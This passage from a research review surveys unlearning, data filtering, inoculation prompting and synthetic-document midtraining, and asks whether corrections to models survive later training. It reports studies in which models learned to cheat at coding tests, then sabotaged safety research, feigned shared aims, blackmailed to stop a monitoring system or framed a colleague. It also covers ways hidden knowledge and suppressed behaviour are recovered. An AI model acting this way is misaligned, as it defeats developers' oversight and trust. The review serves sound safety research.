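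Training on synthetic documents covers old knowledge more thoroughly because it teaches the new claim in many different ways. After this training, probes usually classified the old fact as false, which is the best evidence that an additive method can displace a belief. Displacing a belief doesn't delete the information, though. The model trained to accept that cakes should be baked at 450°F still retained the information that 350°F was common advice. This is usually the desired result for a factual correction, because a well-informed person knows both the right answer and the popular mistake.

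If a model can recall a fact by several routes, blocking all of them would also damage related knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, so removing everything that contributes to a fact about one virus would also remove part of what the model knows about other viruses. According to Infobae, they suspect that a technique that truly erased hazardous information might not do well on current benchmarks, which reward keeping everything outside the target. If so, the benchmarks have favored methods that only hide the information.

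In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off in open-weight models. Edits and unlearning often failed to cover alternative encodings of the same text, and updates that covered more of them disturbed more neighbouring facts.

A model can also use inference to get around the loss of specific knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a model that has lost one chemical synthesis but works out how to make a harmful substance from other starting materials. It also warns that unlearning can interfere with a model's robustness, and that performance losses can add up when several safety techniques are combined.

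Some researchers think the remedy is more precise targeting. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used interpretability tools to find what represents a concept inside Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and removed it from the parameters. Accuracy on the target concept fell to as little as 7.7%, a modest improvement over leading methods, but the erasure was up to 31% more specific and up to 38% more robust. These are best-case figures, and greater robustness doesn't mean the erasure is permanent, but they are some evidence that knowledge can be removed from a trained model, not just hidden.

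Two of the same researchers have since found what may be another part of the model that erasure methods neglect. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) observe that people can often still recover knowledge that has supposedly been erased from a model's parameters. They hypothesise that this is partly because the methods overlook the embedding layer, the table at the start of a model that turns each token into a list of numbers. The known gaps are getting more specific, which is encouraging, but a developer who closes this one can't be sure that no others remain.

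### Knowledge that was never there

The redundancy argument is a much weaker objection to filtering. In the toy model, a fact the model never learned has no routes, so Seattle's score is zero no matter how the question is phrased.

The results from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models support this. Those models scored at chance when the researchers compared the probability of each answer, while the same kind of measurement revealed hidden knowledge in 14 of the 23 unlearned checkpoints. The subjects and models differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but one would expect this contrast if the knowledge was absent from the filtered models and only hidden in the unlearned ones.

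Finetuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but not filtering. This comparison is cleaner because the biology was the same in both cases. If the Wikipedia text had taught the models hazardous biology, the filtered models should have learned it too. They didn't, so the circuit-broken model must have had the knowledge already.

Filtered models are also useful for checking other claims of hidden knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by disturbing the activations, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, although the models had little hazardous knowledge to find. The scores didn't rise when the models had to judge each answer separately. The team thinks the attack may have taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. A higher score on such a test therefore may not show that an unlearned model kept the knowledge, and researchers should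 ideally run the same attack on a model that never had it.

Filtering can also fail, because a filter misses some documents, a capable model can infer some of what was removed, and a user can paste the rest into the prompt. These failures don't depend on the developer leaving a copy of the knowledge in the weights, which is the weakness of edits and unlearning. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap's results led them to doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that wasn't on the list of data to remove. They suggest separating dangerous information during training instead, which is what GRAM's modules attempt.

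### When covering is enough

Supporters of additive correction can accept nearly all of this and still argue that it doesn't matter for most corrections. If a model names the wrong prime minister, nobody gains much by extracting the old name after the correction. The developer needs the new name to come up reliably in ordinary use, including when people phrase the question oddly or ask about something that depends on the answer. Many edits fail that standard, but meeting it doesn't require erasing the old fact.

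The argument also has some force for dangerous knowledge, as long as the company keeps the weights private. A user who reaches the model only through an interface can't restore its neurons or finetune it freely. The company controls how the user's text is turned into tokens. It can also monitor and filter inputs and outputs, close the accounts of people who keep probing, and patch the correction when someone finds a way around it. If the correction slows an attacker down, these other defences have more time to work.

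But the Microsoft study shows the risk of relying on the interface alone, since strategic prompts were enough to change the results. A thousand users who each try a different wording also search thoroughly, as a group, for a route to the old knowledge that the added information doesn't cover. The protection ends permanently if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

Covering information is even less adequate when a company has promised to delete it. Inc. Russia points out that companies train models on internal documents and may later have to remove trade secrets, personal data or material whose licence has expired. A model that no longer mentions a customer's medical history may be safe in everyday use. But the company can't truthfully tell the customer that it deleted the history if only a few dozen neurons keep the model from repeating it.

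## Whether an added correction survives later training

A correction that leaves the old knowledge in place depends on the surrounding weights staying the same, but developers usually change them. They finetune the model for a new customer, train it to reason for longer, or run more reinforcement learning to make it better at programming.

Edits to single facts often weaken under this kind of training. Corrections to a model's behavior can be harder to preserve, because the later training may reward the behavior the developer tried to prevent. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in models that learn to cheat.

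### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking is possible because a reward only approximates what the developer wants. In reinforcement learning on a programming task, the reward usually depends on whether the code passes some tests. A model can therefore get the same reward as it would for a real solution by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or code that ends the program before any test runs.

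Training on one narrow kind of misconduct can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first described it in models they had finetuned to write insecure code without telling the user. Even harmless data can have this effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned a model on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned.

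MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning in 2025. According to Jose and Stastny, the models in that study learned to cheat at coding tasks, then sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

A plausible explanation is that pretraining has taught the model what sort of character cheats, so later training that makes cheating more likely also makes that character's other traits more likely.

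### Asking for the bad behaviour

To design a reward that a model can't earn by cheating, a developer would have to foresee every way it could cheat. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead of the reward. During training, the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour or says that it is acceptable in this setting. The developer removes that text before releasing the model.

Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model still often used capitals but answered in English. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" likewise greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the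 narrow behaviour in the training data, including writing insecure code.

The proposed reason is that the prompt makes the bad examples less surprising. Ordinary training pushes up the score of each token in an example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a token typical of cheating has a probability of 0.05 under a normal prompt and 0.9 under a prompt that asks for cheating, the second prompt reduces the push from 0.95 to 0.1, which leaves much less pressure to change the model's general character.

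If this is right, a prompt that gets more cheating out of the untrained model should also protect better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four of five cases. The fifth case used a pretrained model that didn't follow instructions, so none of the prompts made it cheat. Small changes in wording also mattered a lot. In a test of flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it were.

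Surprise may explain only part of the benefit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to using any fixed prompt during training. In this explanation, the model associates whatever it learns with that prompt and shows less of it when the prompt is absent.

An inoculated model can still behave badly for anyone who recreates the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated GPT-4.1 models misbehaved again under various system prompts, including a benign one. Africa and Holmes therefore replace the English prompt with a new token, which they delete before release so that users can't type it. They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on reckless advice about extreme sports. When given the English prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after an improved form of ordinary inoculation,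 and 0.1% of the time after inoculation with the token. The method hides the behaviour without deleting it, so an attacker with the weights could still search for another prompt that triggers it. On the study's two other models, this search brought back much of the behaviour in one and about half as much in the second.

Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found it the most reliable of the remedies they tried, but Africa and Holmes cite later work in which it gave only partial protection. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

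This approach also requires the developer to write the prompts for the later training, so it doesn't help if a customer does the finetuning or if nobody realises that the training rewards cheating.

### Documents that approve of cheating

Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance. If putting the sentence "cheating is acceptable here" in the prompt protects a model, then training the model to believe something similar might protect it in any later training.

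Their 56,000 synthetic documents, totaling about 200 million tokens, described a world in which researchers saw reward hacking as useful because it exposes flaws in a task so that developers can fix them. One was a magazine article dated 2035 about how AI researchers had learned to welcome loopholes. They used a LoRA adapter to train Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones.

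The model then received 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a correct solution would fail. The system prompt described two ways to cheat. Models with and without the documents both ended up cheating nearly every time.

Jose and Stastny measured misconduct by averaging ten scores, eight of them from an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking the law. After learning to cheat, all four runs with the documents scored worse than any of the five without them, and their average was worse on each of the ten measures. Inoculation prompting, which put the same message in the prompt, kept models without the documents close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

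Part of the gap was there before any reinforcement learning. Reading the documents alone raised the score in the monitoring scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to the average of ten. Jose and Stastny don't know why, and others have criticised that type of scenario as unrealistic. Leaving it out gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
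|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to cheat did about four times as much damage to the model that approved of cheating. Reinforcement learning on a version of the tasks with no loopholes raised misconduct in the model with the documents to only 0.334, so cheating accounts for most of the increase. The documents also made the model start cheating sooner, but this probably doesn't explain the damage, since misconduct stopped rising once the model was cheating all the time.

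The content of the sample article may also explain the failure. It praises AI systems that find loopholes *and tell their developers about them*, whereas the model in training only exploited them. A model that had taken the article seriously might see this as a violation of the article's ideal. However, when the researchers showed the model its own cheating and asked whether it was good behaviour, it approved more than the original model did. The researchers accept that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better.

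### Forming an association and overriding one

To check whether documents could influence this kind of training at all, Jose and Stastny wrote another 19,000. These claimed that AI systems that cheat also tend to be consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their results. Learning to cheat doesn't normally make Llama more consequentialist, but it did after Llama had trained on these documents. The documents alone had little effect on the model's ethical answers.

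The researchers conclude that synthetic documents can form a new association that shapes later training, but do not easily override an old one. The cheese experiment in Model Spec Midtraining also fits this conclusion, since pretraining had not already taught the model whether a taste for cream cheese comes from thrift or patriotism.

A toy example shows why the two tasks differ. Suppose learning to cheat raises every trait associated with cheating by the strength of the association, and pretraining has linked cheating to general misconduct with a strength of 5 and to consequentialism with a strength of 0. Adding documents that link cheating to consequentialism with a strength of 2 then makes a visible difference. If the documents instead link cheating to helpfulness with a strength of 2, the link to misconduct stays at 5, so the model's general conduct still gets worse when it learns to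 cheat, even though it now describes cheating favorably. The link to misconduct may even strengthen, because documents that defend reward hacking also often mention that people consider it dangerous. Jose and Stastny suspect that something like this happened.

Whether a set of documents forms or overrides an association depends partly on how one describes it, since, as the researchers point out, a link between cheating and helpfulness is also new. They tested one model with one set of tasks, and reward hacking may be unusual because AI researchers have written so much about its dangers.

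### Giving bad behaviour a new label

If forming associations is easier than overriding them, a developer could try teaching a model a new association and using it for inoculation. Tan and colleagues did this on a small scale. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. An inoculation prompt that relied on such an association worked after this training but not before.

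O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this on a larger scale. The group includes researchers who worked on *Alignment Pretraining* and on OpenAI's follow-up. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model to name a quarantine mode. They midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly in this mode and well otherwise, then finetuned it on 200,000 ordinary chat conversations, none of which mentioned the mode. Finally, they finetuned it on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt saying it was in quarantine mode.

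When tested without that prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same system prompts but not the documents. On six broader tests, the average rates of misconduct were 17% and 41%, respectively. The association therefore survived a sizeable round of unrelated training and still limited the harm from bad data. This is the best evidence that midtraining on documents can protect a model from what it learns later.

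However, the method can't protect a model from later training that someone else controls, because the developer has to put the new token into the prompts for that training. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no documents, did better on the risky advice and about as well on the broader tests.

Plain English could also trigger the quarantine mode without the new token. Telling the finished model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised its rate of broad misconduct from 17% to 37%. Some of the protection had little to do with what the documents said about misconduct, since documents in which the mode made AIs talk constantly about baking still lowered the broad rate to 22%.

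The method also did not work reliably on other models in the same family. It was ineffective at 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results at 550 billion, though O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model. Increasing the documents from 300 million tokens to 1.8 billion raised broad misconduct from 19% to 26%. This may be because every document shows an AI behaving badly, with the condition that this happens only in quarantine. Models are poor at learning such conditions from documents, so with enough repetition they may learn the bad behaviour better than the restriction.

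### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Examples of good behavior might last better than permission to misbehave, because they don't require the model to do anything strange. Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of such examples persisted after post-training, but their study did not include reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested the same documents in conditions closer to those of a commercial reasoning model.

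The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well (about 340 million tokens), another on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave badly, and a third on neither set. They then put all three through finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. They left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

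On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions that had no matching documents. All three models chose the good option far more often than those in the original study, which left less room for improvement.

The order did not hold across seven tests in a chat format, one of which used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to draw deceptive replies. The model trained on documents about good AIs and the model trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same on five of the seven. The good-AI model did better on a blackmail scenario, and the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the model trained without either set of documents.

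The averages for all three were statistically indistinguishable on tests of how the models behaved as agents, such as whether they secretly broke rules or cheated on impossible coding tasks. The good documents gave the best result on two of these tests and the worst on another.

Surprisingly, stories about treacherous AIs help about as much as stories about trustworthy ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make the subject of alignment more prominent, so the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. If so, the documents don't help in the way originally intended, which was to give the model a better character to imitate.

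Supporters of the method can reply that the results are better than OpenAI's summary implies. OpenAI says there that the effects tend to disappear with reasoning training, but the differences on the multiple-choice questions remained afterwards. Reading about AI conduct improved some of the chat results with no safety training and no measurable loss of ability. The documents were also written quickly for a narrow experiment and were not designed to improve agents' behaviour.

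This reply is fair, and it changes how we should interpret the experiment. The documents' influence never extended far beyond situations like those they described, and this was a larger problem than reinforcement learning erasing it. A broader collection of documents might do better, but the results for the misaligned documents would still need an explanation.

### A charter and 164 examples

In OpenAI's experiment, the later training was mostly unrelated to the lesson of the documents. Baines and colleagues studied what happens when a small part of the later training contradicts that lesson.

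The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk is supposed to choose crews by following a charter, whose rules cover skill, recent work and seniority but not price. A clerk could instead choose the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and then gave it ordinary instruction training.

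Next, they finetuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples taught the task without showing the clerk's motive. On assignments where the two motives led to different choices, the model then followed the charter 90% of the time. In another version, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk passed over the charter's choice for a cheaper crew. That model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The table shows how often each model followed the charter.

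| Midtraining documents | No conflicting examples (%) | 164 favour the cheapest crew (%) | 164 favour the charter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89 | 17 | 94 |

Using five times as many documents increased resistance to later training by four percentage points. Later training also weakened the opposite preference. A model midtrained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and training it on 164 examples favouring the charter cut this to 46%.

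The result is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests. A clerk who always picks the cheapest crew fits every example, while one who follows the charter gets 164 wrong. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so those 164 are the only evidence from finetuning about which motive is right. Suppose each of those choices is a hundred times less likely under the charter than under the rival motive. If the choices are treated as independent, together they favour the rival by a factor of 10³²⁸, which no reasonable prior belief in the charter could outweigh.

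The result is still just as worrying for a developer, because real training data probably contains some examples that reward a bad motive, and a task that rewards cheating can supply thousands of them. Most of the benefit of midtraining also disappeared when the researchers used a mixture in which 10% of examples favoured each motive and 80% favoured neither.

The model's stated values did not reveal the problem. With or without the 164 examples, it could recall the charter's rules, recited them when asked how it would choose a crew, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about equally often. A developer who interviewed both versions would have thought them equally faithful to the charter. Jose and Stastny's model also still gave favorable answers about a belief that didn't guide what it learned, so tests of belief depth can't replace a test after the later training.

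Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the finetuning examples never show. Seven of the charter's rules could decide between crews, but the finetuning examples depended on only five. All the examples now favoured the charter over price. The models followed those five rules almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. The documents raised the rate at which models followed the other two rules from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

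Even this gain depended partly on demonstrations in the documents, many of which included a worked assignment. The gain shrank on both models when the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions. In a related test on a 12-billion-parameter model finetuned on examples that fitted both motives, the full documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents without worked examples raised it to only 37%.

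Documents worked even less well in a second invented setting, a version of Python in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Finetuning models on four of its rules made them *less* likely to follow four other rules described in their midtraining documents.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence, even though the tasks never favoured one motive over the other. For this test, the researchers added the weight changes from midtraining to a finished chat model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the model with charter documents followed the charter only about eight percentage points more often than the model without them, and both usually chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

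Most of these results come from a single training run, and choosing crews in a fictional port is very different from resisting the temptation to deceive someone. An advantage of the invented world is that the model had no earlier beliefs about the charter for the documents to override. The experiments therefore tested whether documents could form an association, which they are supposed to do well. The documents did form one, but it did not survive a small amount of contrary evidence.

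### Why Anthropic's results look better

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on documents about Claude's constitution behaved better than other models, and still did after reinforcement learning. Several differences between the studies could explain why their results look so much better.

The amount of text can't be the main reason the results differ, although Jose and Stastny note that their documents amount to very little next to pretraining and that companies may use far more. Anthropic got a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, whereas Baines and colleagues used up to a billion tokens and O'Brien and colleagues found that more could be worse. The size of the model may matter more. Documents had no effect on the motives of a 4-billion-parameter model in the charter experiments, and Anthropic's models may be better at inferring how a document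 applies to their own behavior. But there were also failures at 70 and 110 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone isn't enough.

The documents also differed in that OpenAI's were fictional scenarios about various AIs, while Anthropic's discussed the character that the model would go on to play and the reasons behind its values. Giving reasons can't be the whole difference, because OpenAI's documents also explained why each AI rejected the alternative. The difference might be that Anthropic's documents described the model's own character. That would at least remove the need to generalize from "some AIs behave well" to "I behave well", which OpenAI's model may never have done.

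Demonstrations may better explain why the correction lasted. Anthropic followed the documents with conversations that showed the intended behavior, and Li and colleagues found that combining documents with conversations worked much better than using documents alone. The charter experiments also support this explanation. However, an Anthropic model that received only generic conversations after the documents also kept its lead.

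There is also a direct counterexample. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) studied the broad misconduct that can appear when developers finetune a model to help with every request. They tried to prevent it by combining synthetic documents with conversations based on a constitution, much as Anthropic did. According to Jose and Stastny, adding the documents worked no better than using the conversations alone. Models trained on the documents were more likely to misbehave under particular conditions.

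The choice between adapters and full training probably matters less. Jose and Stastny trained a LoRA adapter and suggest that changing all the weights might have had more effect on later training. O'Brien and colleagues got their positive result by changing all the weights. But Baines and colleagues also changed all the weights, in midtraining, and then overrode the result with a LoRA adapter trained on a few thousand short examples.

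The behaviour rewarded in later training explains more of the pattern than any of these factors. Anthropic's reinforcement learning favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Tice and colleagues' models went through conventional post-training, which also favours good conduct. OpenAI's training barely covered the subject, and the benefit there was small and inconsistent. In the two experiments where documents failed most clearly, the later training rewarded cheating or included examples of the rival motive.

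The studies in this comparison still differ in many other ways. The comparison also doesn't explain why the documents used by O'Brien and colleagues held up fairly well against openly harmful data. In that study, however, the prompt described the harmful data as belonging to a special mode, so the data didn't contradict what the model had learned from the documents.

None of these studies put Anthropic's documents through training that rewards cheating, so a developer can't assume that they would protect a model there.
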